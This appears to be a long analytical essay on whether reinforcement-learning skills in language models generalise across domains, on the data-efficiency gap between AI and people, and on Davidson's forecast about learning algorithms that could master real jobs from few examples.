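Liu and colleagues report that training on Sokoban led to stronger generalisation than training on the more realistic ALFWorld, but they found only that it reduced performance less. One version of the model had an 18.0% success rate in the laboratory, which fell to 13.0% after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld. The larger drop with ALFWorld is surprising because household chores are much more like laboratory work than box-pushing is. Both the chores and the laboratory work involve picking up objects, opening containers and moving between rooms.

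To explain this, Liu and colleagues point to two kinds of complexity. One is how much information the model has to read at each step. A typical Sokoban state takes 3,114 characters to describe, compared with 1,572 in ALFWorld. The other is how long a plan the task requires. Attempts averaged 44.0 steps in Sokoban and 42.0 in ALFWorld, with failures counted as 50. The difference in steps is small, and four environments are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers call this part of their evidence indicative.

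They then tested the first explanation more directly. In half of the training rollouts, they added irrelevant details to what the model read, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a nearby monitor, without changing the task. Going by the success rates in the paper, the model's combined score in the other environments was 6% to 33% higher than after ordinary training. The paper's summary gives gains of up to 42.5%, which its success rates don't support. Most of the difference came from performance falling less during training. For example, success at shopping was 34.4% before Sokoban training, and fell to 24.8% with the added details and 15.0% without them.

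This is useful for developers because clutter takes almost no effort to add, and it counts against the claim that only faithful copies of real workplaces can teach transferable skills. However, real workplaces are full of clutter, so an environment built from actual company records may already include it.

Liu and colleagues also found evidence for broad coverage in training. Before RL, they briefly trained one version of the model on supervised examples from three of the environments, leaving out Sokoban. RL on Sokoban then reduced that version's success rate at shopping by 11%, compared with 56% for the version without supervised training. But performance on Sokoban became more fragile. RL on shopping reduced the Sokoban success rate by 36% after supervised training, but raised it slightly without that training.

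The model was thus less likely to forget its skills in a domain when training included a few examples from it. These examples could be easy to collect. For shopping and household chores, they were the model's own attempts, including failures. To stop a model from forgetting, developers may need examples from many domains, but far fewer from each than they would need to teach a job from the beginning.

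### Variety against authenticity

Sancaktar and colleagues found a more encouraging result at the same distance. They used a larger AI model to write problems about short Python programs, then trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of them. In one version, every problem asked the model to write a program that matched a description and some examples. In the other, the researchers divided the 20,000 equally among four environments:

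- writing a program from a description and examples
- finding an input that would produce a given output
- predicting the output for a given input
- finding an input that would make a program fail a test

The model trained in all four environments did better than the single-environment model on two sets of mathematics problems, although neither had trained on mathematics. On programming contest problems, it solved slightly fewer on the first attempt but more within ten attempts.

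Training on the four synthetic environments also led to higher mathematics scores than training on 25,000 real contest problems, both for Qwen3-8B and for a Llama model of the same size. The variety of the problems mattered more here than whether they were real. Synthetic problems don't seem to help just by being synthetic, because when Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 of a single kind to the real ones, Qwen3-8B's mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly.

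Programming and mathematics are a favourable pair for testing transfer, because both reward careful step-by-step reasoning and have answers a computer can check. Reed is also asking about records of people doing their jobs, and contest problems are a poor substitute for those. The experiment shows that a developer can get more from four inexpensive environments than from one large archive, but not whether any number of programming puzzles would help a model to value an office block.

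### One large model in one simulated company

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained the largest model, GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. The experiment comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers. The model works as a customer-support agent at CoreCraft, a simulated retailer of computer parts. The simulation has 23 tools and more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records.

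The model trained on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 rollouts per task. An AI grader scored each rollout against a checklist written by experts, and the reward was the share of items the rollout met. In the CoreCraft test, the model passed a task only if it met every item.

| Test | Distance from the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 other CoreCraft tasks | New tasks in a known environment | 25.4% | 36.8% |
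| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | New environment of the same kind | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (108 tasks across 32 applications) | Mostly new domains | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gains on the outside tests are smaller in percentage points, but the difference is smaller in relative terms. Success rose by 45% on CoreCraft and by 36% on Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The model also became more consistent, completing 19 of the Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10. It improved by 2 to 4.5 points on a test of calling software functions correctly, on which it already scored above 90%.

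Mehta and colleagues found that, on CoreCraft, the trained model was better at doing steps in the right order, applying date limits and other conditions, and writing complete replies. It also took more steps on Toolathlon, about 33 instead of 28, which may mean it checked more of its work. Many office jobs require these habits, so it's plausible that they would carry over.

The trained model's results still varied widely by type of work. It succeeded on 38% of attempts at data analysis and finance tasks, compared with 13% of attempts at monitoring and operations tasks. These figures are rough because most categories had only 5 to 20 tasks.

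The study tested one model in one environment and did not compare CoreCraft with a simpler version. Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the environment's quality, variety and realism, but the experiment does not separate the effect of realism from that of complexity, which Liu and colleagues found more important. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that realistic environments are worth buying. The gain on Toolathlon was about seven more tasks out of 108, so an independent replication would be valuable.

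Liu and colleagues also trained on one environment at a time, yet their model usually got worse elsewhere. Several differences could explain the different results. GLM 4.6 is about 45 times as large as their model. It could use business tools before the training began, and all the outside tests required tools of some kind. Moving from household chores to a shopping site changes nearly everything the model reads and every command it can give. The published results don't show whether a larger model generalises better or the tests were closer to the training than the names of the domains suggest.

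### What practitioners think

People who train models see many unpublished results, but they don't agree either. In September, Patel (2026) asked three of them, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a scenario in which AI becomes extremely good at everything developers put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between simulation and reality limits its usefulness. This is almost exactly the outcome expected under the broad-data view. Millidge considers it unlikely because he thinks skills learned by RL already generalise well enough in practice.

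John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects progress to depend on models' weakest areas. He says each new model catches up with people in some respects but is still held back by poor judgement and an inability to check its own work. People are amazed for about a month, and then it starts to "feel dumb". If he is right, a model's worst gaps matter more than how well it generalises on average, and a developer is unlikely to find those gaps by testing the skills it trained.

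Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, wondered how far the current combination of transformers (the standard design for language models) and RL is from the best possible learner. If the gap is large, a much better method could exist, but today's AI might not be able to find it.

Later in the discussion, Millidge gave mid-training much of the credit for RL working better than many people expected a year ago, according to 张's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *我们距离RSI还有多远*. In mid-training, developers train a model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning before RL begins. Millidge thinks this takes the model about 80% of the way to its final state. If he is right, some of the breadth that people attribute to RL was already there. That would fit the finding by Liu and colleagues that earlier exposure protects a skill.

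O'Neill said that RL changes a model's weights only slightly, which helps the model keep its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add. O'Neill was comparing RL with other ways of updating a model, so the claim doesn't contradict the losses that Liu and colleagues measured. It suggests that RL is better at teaching a model to use what it knows than at teaching it the facts of an unfamiliar trade. Those facts would have to come from pretraining, mid-training or documents the model can read while working.

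O'Neill also warned against reading too much into smooth averages. A model's success rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90% while its average over dozens of tasks rises steadily. A developer could see steady overall progress without knowing which untested skills had suddenly improved.

Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models and now leads model development at Cursor, is more sceptical than Millidge. Web Directions' *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, a summary of an interview from late 2025, reports his view that RL doesn't generalise beyond the training distribution, meaning the range of situations a model was trained on. The two may disagree less than it seems, because if a new repository counts as part of the training distribution, He and colleagues found no generalisation beyond it.

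Developers could also arrange the work so that the model has less generalising to do. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue that developers keep buying environments largely because leading models are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve unfamiliar problems. They propose relying more on the harness, the software around a model that decides what each request to it contains. A good harness can break a long or unfamiliar job into pieces that resemble tasks the model has practised. They report that what a model learns inside such a harness carries over to longer tasks and to other domains with a similar structure.

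If this works widely, developers could cover the common pieces of work instead of whole occupations, and there are presumably far fewer such pieces than occupations. But a person or system still has to work out how to divide each job. That is easy for a long document and much harder for a factory's production schedule, where only a few employees may know which steps depend on which.

### How much coverage the results call for

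The experiments support the broad-data view most strongly on variety. For the same amount of practice, models gained more from new repositories and apps than from variants of familiar ones, and more from varied environments than from repeated tasks. Narrow training could also damage skills that it left out. A company that wants a model to do most jobs therefore has good reason to keep widening the model's training.

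Reinforcement learning improved models' performance on repositories and apps that were not in their training tasks, and GLM 4.6 improved at some very different work after training only on customer support. One would expect this if many failures come from general habits, as the stray black squares in GPT-5's documents did. These results therefore don't show that the data has to cover every job.

As a rough calculation, suppose the reducible loss fell with the number of occupations as it does with the number of repositories, with an exponent of 0.44. Going from about 190 occupations to all 900 would then halve the reducible loss on work the model had not practised. The first fifth of the occupations would bring much of the benefit, but adding the rest would still be a large improvement. Occupations differ from each other far more than Python repositories do, so skills probably transfer less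 well between them, which would strengthen the case for covering more occupations.

The success rates are also low. The best result on unseen repositories in the comparison of worlds and variants was 26.1%, and GLM 4.6 reached 25.6% on Toolathlon. An improvement of seven or eight points is good evidence that some skill carries over, but these models are still far from ready for an employer to use in a new field without further training. The tests measure finished models, so they can't rule out a better learning algorithm that would pick up a new field quickly.

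The same numbers also may not apply to the leading models, since He and colleagues say they haven't tested at frontier scale. In their mathematics runs, the exponent for environments was 0.38 with 4 billion weights, 0.41 with 8 billion and 0.43 with 14 billion. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that larger models benefit less from variety. At much larger sizes, variety could help less or more. A frontier model has already been trained on so many kinds of software that one more may add little, but it may also be better at generalising from each.

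An AI company could find out how far skills learned by reinforcement learning generalise by repeating the comparison of worlds and variants on a frontier model, leaving whole occupations out of the training and testing the model on them.

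## How much less data a better learner would need

The experiments on generalisation all used existing training methods, but Davidson's forecast is about a learner that nobody has built yet, one that could learn a job from no more examples than a person needs. Estimates of how much more data today's methods need than people do vary a great deal, depending on what they include.

### The gap between people and AI

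In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood. That total is about right if people are awake for 16 hours a day, which gives about 105,000 waking hours and 210 million words over 18 years. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. His estimate that models are trained on "close to a million fold" more data than people receive is therefore near the top of his range.

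The driving comparison is weaker. Patel's ratio of at least 1,000 counts the teenager's first sixteen years as practice. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours, so self-driving systems would have needed at least 93 million hours, or 2.3 billion miles at 25 miles an hour. Tesla's customers may have driven that far, but Waymo's driverless cars have driven 270 million miles, which would take nearly 11 million hours at the same speed. That is about 115 times the teenager's waking hours, or about 540,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice. Neither ratio measures how much data Waymo needed, because the cars drove those miles after the system already worked.

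For the data debate, the gap in later learning matters more than the gap in pretraining, because developers teach new skills to models that have already read the internet. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. A model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Most people learn a job from a handful of colleagues. If it is fair to compare those colleagues with the hundreds of experts, AI would have to become perhaps a hundred times more sample-efficient, rather than a million times, to learn a new skill as a person does. This crude estimate is closer to what Davidson's forecast requires.

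### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that evolution trained the human brain long before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result of that training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is only 750 megabytes if each of its 3 billion base pairs counts as 2 bits. A model with 5 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, or over 13,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a set of trained weights. Patel thinks it supplied the goals and settings of the learning process instead.

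This is a good answer, but it also supports Davidson. If the inherited part of a human learner fits in less than a gigabyte, the missing piece in AI may be a fairly compact design. Researchers could in principle find that design without collecting more data about jobs, though a compact design can still be very hard to find.

Patel estimates that a person takes in tens or hundreds of billions of tokens during childhood if we count sight, hearing and the other senses as well as words. At 100 billion, the gap shrinks to between 100 and 2,000 times. He doesn't think the extra data explains much, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. But this only shows that no single sense is essential. The senses together could still contribute a lot, since a blind child hears and touches things all day.

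Comparing total amounts of data is also flawed, because some of a language model's data goes toward knowledge that no one person has. Language models predict text much better than people do, in dozens of languages and on subjects from tax law to virology. A fairer test would compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same level in one subject. Patel's examples of driving and learning a new programming language come closer to this than his count of words does.

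### Why larger models can't close the gap

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so a model 20 times the size might seem likely to learn as efficiently as a person. Patel's reply uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022 after training more than 400 language models. The largest had about 16 billion weights, so applying the law to current models is a long extrapolation. It predicts loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text:

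L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and A and B are constants. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. DeepMind estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

Patel's limit follows in four steps:

1. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when A/N^α = (β/α) × B/D^β. A model trained this way is called compute-optimal.
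2. The second and third terms of its loss therefore add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With unlimited weights, the second term disappears. A smaller dataset D′ then gives the same loss if B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. E, A and B cancel out, so the limit is the same for a compute-optimal model of any size. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI refitted the law and estimated α at 0.348 and β at 0.366, which lowers the limit to about 7.1.

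But many models aren't compute-optimal. Developers often train a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense. In a model trained on 100 times the optimal data for its size, more of the loss comes from the model being small, so enlarging it saves far more data:

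| Starting model | Change | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 20 times the weights | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Compute-optimal | Unlimited weights | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Trained on 100 times the optimal data | 20 times the weights | 45 times | 68 times |
| Trained on 100 times the optimal data | Unlimited weights | 140 times | 180 times |

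It isn't clear which rows apply to the leading models. DeepMind's rule of thumb was 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens would be about optimal. But many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and DeepMind didn't fit the law to models like that.

Even with a 180-fold saving in data, a 50,000-fold gap would still be nearly 300-fold. The gap almost closes only if sensory data is counted too. A hundred trillion tokens is 1,000 times a childhood of 100 billion, so a 140-fold saving would leave a gap of about sevenfold. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He is probably right, but by a smaller margin than his factor of ten suggests. The scaling law also covers only text prediction, so a larger model might still need far fewer examples to learn a new job after pretraining.

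### Whether better data or better algorithms drove progress

If larger models won't be enough, the algorithms have to improve. Patel doubts that their sample efficiency has improved much, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but can't copy training techniques that way.

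In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) reaches a similar view from experience of training models. The essay lists only a few truly algorithmic improvements with a large effect, mainly mid-training and RL on tasks with checkable answers, and both depend heavily on their datasets. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Ho thinks the common name for this, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer.

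For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published training recipe (including the model's design and training settings) and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ computing operations, models trained on the newer text needed 12.0 times less computation to reach the same performance, and models trained with the newer recipes needed 3.7 times less. The two effects were mostly independent.

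These models used about a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that a large training run takes. Patel and Han warn that selecting text carefully may matter less for big models, which have room to store a lot of low-quality material. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

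Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, appears to disagree with Millidge. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. This figure shows that extra computing power wasn't the main cause of the growth, but it doesn't separate better algorithms from better data, so Kaplan and Millidge could both be right.

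The difference matters for Davidson's forecasts, which extrapolate past software progress. If much of that progress came from collecting what human experts already know, further progress will get harder once AI is better than the experts. In his Forethought essay, Davidson accepts this and expects a one-time slowdown. AI would have to produce better demonstrations than any it had seen, for example by thinking longer about each one. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the software intelligence explosion.

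### Less computation is not the same as less data

Most of these estimates measure savings in computation, which can be very different from savings in data. By the original Chinchilla constants, halving the data for a compute-optimal model without raising its loss would require 2.4 times as many weights and about 21% more training computation. By the usual measure, this would be a loss of efficiency, even though the model needs only half the data. Conversely, a design that uses only a quarter of its weights for each token reduces training computation without necessarily reducing the number of tokens needed.

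*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how AI companies probably calculate their gains from better algorithms. A company estimates how much computation last year's algorithms would have needed to match this year's model, then divides that by the computation this year's model used. The calculation doesn't include the amount of data. In Davidson's invented example, 10²⁶ operations divided by 3 × 10²⁵ gives about a threefold gain.

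But saving computation usually saves some data too. The best way to use extra computation is to increase the number of weights and the amount of data, each by roughly the square root of the increase in computation. So if the 2019 recipe needs 3.7 times as much computation as the 2025 one to reach the same score, it needs about twice the data. By this rough estimate, better recipes halved the data requirement in six years. At that pace, AI would take about 40 years to close a hundredfold gap with people and more than 90 to close a 50,000-fold one. Davidson's forecast depends on progress becoming much faster or taking a different form.

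When a competition fixes the dataset, better data can't explain the progress. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, using the same eight chips and the same text. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* presents METR's analysis of 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, over which the training time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. But faster code counts as much as faster learning in a speedrun, so the amount of data the model needs has probably fallen by much less.

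### What the recent fall in pretraining loss shows

OpenAI's models may have begun to improve faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

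This burst could mean that OpenAI found a much better way to learn from text, but a more ordinary explanation is that it was catching up after a delay. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have quickly used the computing power it had accumulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, which fits gw's account. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

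Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns from RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. The reverse may have happened this year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), loss fell faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in two broad capability indices.

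Loss can fall because a developer used more weights, more text, better text or a better algorithm. To measure sample efficiency, an AI company would have to train each year's algorithm on the same dataset, with as much computation as it could use, and compare the results. Those results would be a far better guide to Davidson's forecast than any of the published curves.

### New training algorithms

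Davidson expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion, and he describes four routes. One is to improve the algorithms that train a model from scratch. Human-level sample efficiency is possible, since people achieve it, but Davidson is unsure that this route would be enough alone because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has increased.

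Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, came close to testing this directly. They asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of text, about Patel's figure for a childhood, with unlimited computation. They repeated the text many times, enlarged the models, used about 30 times the usual weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small and discourages memorisation) and combined the predictions of several models. Together, these changes gave the same loss as a standard approach with 5.2 times as much data.

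These techniques are all familiar, but AI companies had little reason to push them so far while new text was plentiful and computation was the main cost. More easy gains may therefore remain, which gives Davidson's view some support. But a fivefold saving is much smaller than even a hundredfold gap, and the experiment measured how well models predict text rather than how well they learn a job.

### Learning within the context window

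A model can also learn from its context window, without any change to its weights. The context window holds everything the model can read while it works, such as instructions, documents, earlier attempts and its own notes. Davidson points out that models already learn from far fewer examples this way than they do in training.

In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, which is roughly human sample efficiency on a real task. Aycock and colleagues (2025) later found that models got almost all the book's benefit from its example sentences and very little from its explanations of grammar, but a person starting a job has to learn from explanations as well as examples.

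Models show larger weaknesses on harder tests such as CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in early 2026. Each task depends on unfamiliar material in the context, such as an invented system of rules. The best of the ten leading models tested, GPT-5.1, solved about 24% of the tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that score should be treated as a starting point.

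The size of the window is another limit. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, an eight-hour working day comes to about 21,000 tokens, so a million-token window would hold around 47 working days of speech and text. Images of a screen would fill it much sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how researchers have lengthened windows. The original transformer could in principle read text of any length, but the memory it needed soon made long text impractical. A 2019 method reduced the memory needed but lowered quality somewhat, and later methods recovered most of the loss. Another method, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to work with long ones.

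Davidson thinks the context would eventually have to hold more than words. A model would need to build up "neuralese", internal representations that it could keep and reuse as it learned. He thinks this would probably work. It would also make the model's reasoning much harder for people to read, which is a reason for caution even if it solves the data problem.

Some companies already update a model's weights based on how people use it. In September 2025, Cursor reported that it was retraining its code-completion model several times a day on whether users accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The system handled more than 400 million requests a day, so this result shows that a model can keep learning after release when it gets a great deal of feedback, but it isn't evidence that a model could learn the habits of a five-person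 office.

### Getting more from each real example

For automating jobs, the relevant measure is how much real-world data a system needs, regardless of how much synthetic data it generates from that data. Davidson therefore counts synthetic data as a way to improve sample efficiency, and names several methods he finds promising. One is EfficientZero, a 2021 system for playing Atari games. It learns to predict how a game will respond, then uses those predictions to plan its moves and learn more from its recorded play. With two hours of real play on each game, it beat human testers on more than half of the 26 games. The testers had also practised for about two hours, but they had a lifetime of other experience.

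Something similar can work with text. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) started with 265 books and articles containing 1.3 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-weight model directly on these texts didn't help it answer questions about them. The researchers then had a larger model write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in the texts were related. After training on this material, the smaller model answered 56% of the questions correctly without access to the texts, up from 39%.

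The gain required about 350 synthetic tokens for each real one, which is acceptable if computation is cheap and real documents are scarce. A company could do the same with its manuals and old emails. However, the larger model could only restate or connect what the texts contained. If nobody had written down which supplier always delivers late, rewriting the texts would not supply that fact.

### New paradigms

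Davidson's last route is to replace current deep learning with something else. During a software intelligence explosion, a company could have vast numbers of AI researchers try different approaches in parallel. This route has the least evidence, since nobody can measure a method before it exists.

Some unusual designs have done well with little data. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung trained a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and beat several language models thousands of times its size. The network learned from roughly a thousand puzzles and many altered copies of them. But it can only solve grid puzzles, which is a long way from learning to run a warehouse.

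A new paradigm would also bring what Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models are good at AI research partly because they were trained on millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about transformers. No such material would exist for a design that AI had just invented, and a few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough while models still needed many examples to learn. Davidson says AI companies could make up for this by generating a large and varied body of examples, or by improving how models learn from context. He expects the tax to slow progress early in the explosion, when AI's sample efficiency is still poor.

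## Whether a learning algorithm can be checked on a few real tasks

Suppose automated researchers do find a much more sample-efficient learner. They would develop it in a data centre on mostly digital tasks, and someone would then have to find out whether it could learn warehouse work or nursing. In his September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that this takes very little real-world data:

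1. Once AI has automated AI research, it will find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples of a job than a person does.
2. Learning algorithms carry over to new domains, even though trained models often don't.
3. Developers can measure how well an algorithm carries over by trying it on very different digital tasks.
4. An algorithm that works on all of those will very probably work on real jobs, so a few real tasks are enough for the final check.

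Davidson supports the claim that learning algorithms carry over with three examples: AlphaZero, the transformer and human learning.

### Davidson's three examples

DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), using one algorithm and almost identical settings. The main change was the amount of random exploration, which DeepMind scaled to the number of legal moves in each game. AlphaZero needed very little tuning, but it played 44 million games of chess against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. This was possible because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. AlphaZero therefore shows that an algorithm can carry over between domains where practice is unlimited, but most real jobs don't allow unlimited practice.

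Google researchers designed the transformer for translation in 2017. Three years later, another Google team applied it to images by cutting each picture into patches and treating the patches like words. When the team trained it on the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet collection, it scored a few points below image-recognition networks of similar size. It overtook them only after training on 14 million to 300 million images. Researchers later closed much of the gap with training methods tuned for images. The transformer did work on images, but at first it needed far more data than a specialised design. This poses a difficulty for Davidson's argument, which depends on sample efficiency carrying over.

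Davidson's best example is human learning. The brain evolved for life on the savanna but can also learn string theory. He adds that AI companies have advantages evolution lacked, since they can aim for an algorithm that carries over to new tasks, measure whether it does, and try again.

However, human learning evolved in the physical world, among other people, and then carried over to symbols. Davidson's algorithm would have to carry over from symbols to the physical world and to dealing with people. People also designed modern jobs for other people to learn, so it isn't surprising that people can learn them. A learner with different strengths would not have that advantage.

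### Algorithms that did not carry over

These examples are also famous because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of learning algorithms that worked on only one task. The method behind TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in 1992, may be one. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. Researchers then tried the same method on chess and Go, with much less success. A common explanation is that the dice in backgammon force a program to explore many different positions. AlphaZero mastered chess through self-play alone in 2017, 25 years after TD-Gammon.

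Even within one domain, an algorithm can succeed on some tasks and fail on others. In 2015, DeepMind tested an RL algorithm called DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same settings for each. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. DQN's performance depended on how often a game gave feedback, which varies from one Atari game to another.

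*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that the best methods are often designed and tuned for one benchmark. It presents Dreamer, which matched or beat these specialised methods on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, using the same settings throughout. All of those tasks were simulated, but researchers at Berkeley ran an earlier version of Dreamer on four physical robots in 2022. One of them, a four-legged robot, learned to walk in about an hour without a simulator.

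This supports Davidson better than any of his own examples, because an algorithm developed in simulated worlds worked on real machines with little data. However, the task was walking, which is much simpler than a job.

The failures are evidence against the general claim that learning algorithms carry over. They are less of a problem for Davidson's plan, because he only needs some algorithms to carry over and a test that shows which ones do.

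### When the learner is itself a trained network

Davidson's distinction between learning algorithms and trained models blurs when the learning algorithm is also a trained network. One of his routes to sample efficiency is learning within the context window, which he describes in a footnote as an in-between case. The network's fixed weights would implement a learning algorithm, and its temporary internal values would hold what it had learned. If trained networks generalise badly, a learning algorithm that is itself a trained network might too.

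To test whether a learning algorithm that works on some tasks also works on others, researchers have replaced the hand-written rule that updates an RL agent with a neural network trained on many games. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a rule trained on toy problems was competitive with human-designed algorithms on a difficult benchmark. But *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that such rules performed significantly worse in unfamiliar environments.

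*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger attempt at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained one rule on 57 Atari games and another on 103 environments, including the Atari games. The rules worked in unfamiliar games with very different displays and controls, and they became stronger as the training environments grew in number and variety.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained a learning rule without any human-designed games. The dynamics and rewards of the 16 training games came from random neural networks. On four new games from the same generator, new agents trained with the finished rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN agents.

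He also tested the trained rule on six human-designed games, including Breakout and a lunar lander. It scored higher than an untrained rule and lower than DQN on all six. On average, it closed about 43% of the gap between the untrained rule's scores and DQN's, ranging from 19% on Space Invaders to 65% on Acrobot. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach its goal. The generated games offered little practice at that kind of problem because they lasted only 128 steps and gave a reward at every step.

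Gaspard trained the rule only once, on a small budget, so the exact figures could easily change. But someone who had tested it only on more generated games would have greatly overestimated its performance on the human-designed ones.

A trained learner can therefore carry over to new tasks, but how far depends on the variety of its training. This resembles the broad-data view, applied to the learning algorithm instead of the finished model. The important difference is that the variety can come from games, which cost much less than records of people at work.

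### Davidson's test procedure

Davidson proposes three steps:

1. *Develop.* Improve a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. *Test.* Try the method on other digital tasks and a few real ones. Davidson's digital examples include World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government IT systems.
3. *Repeat.* Keep going until a method carries over well.

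*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that does something similar on a small scale. For example, an AI agent might use two collections of images to develop a new way to score an image classifier's errors. The software then trains a classifier with that method on a third collection. It prepares that collection's files only after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't tailor its method to them.

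The resulting algorithms often did worse on the hidden data than on the data the agents had used. Goldie and colleagues also found that tuning the agents' instructions on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in domains left out of the tuning. Davidson's procedure can apparently produce improvements that carry over to new domains, at least within machine learning.

He argues that a method that works across very different digital tasks will probably work on real tasks too. The argument depends on what the digital tasks have in common. World of Warcraft and accounting software look nothing alike, but a developer can restart either after a mistake, run a thousand copies at once and get a score quickly. In real work, a buyer who offends a supplier can't restart the negotiation. An algorithm that relies on restarts could pass every digital test and still fail at tasks like this.

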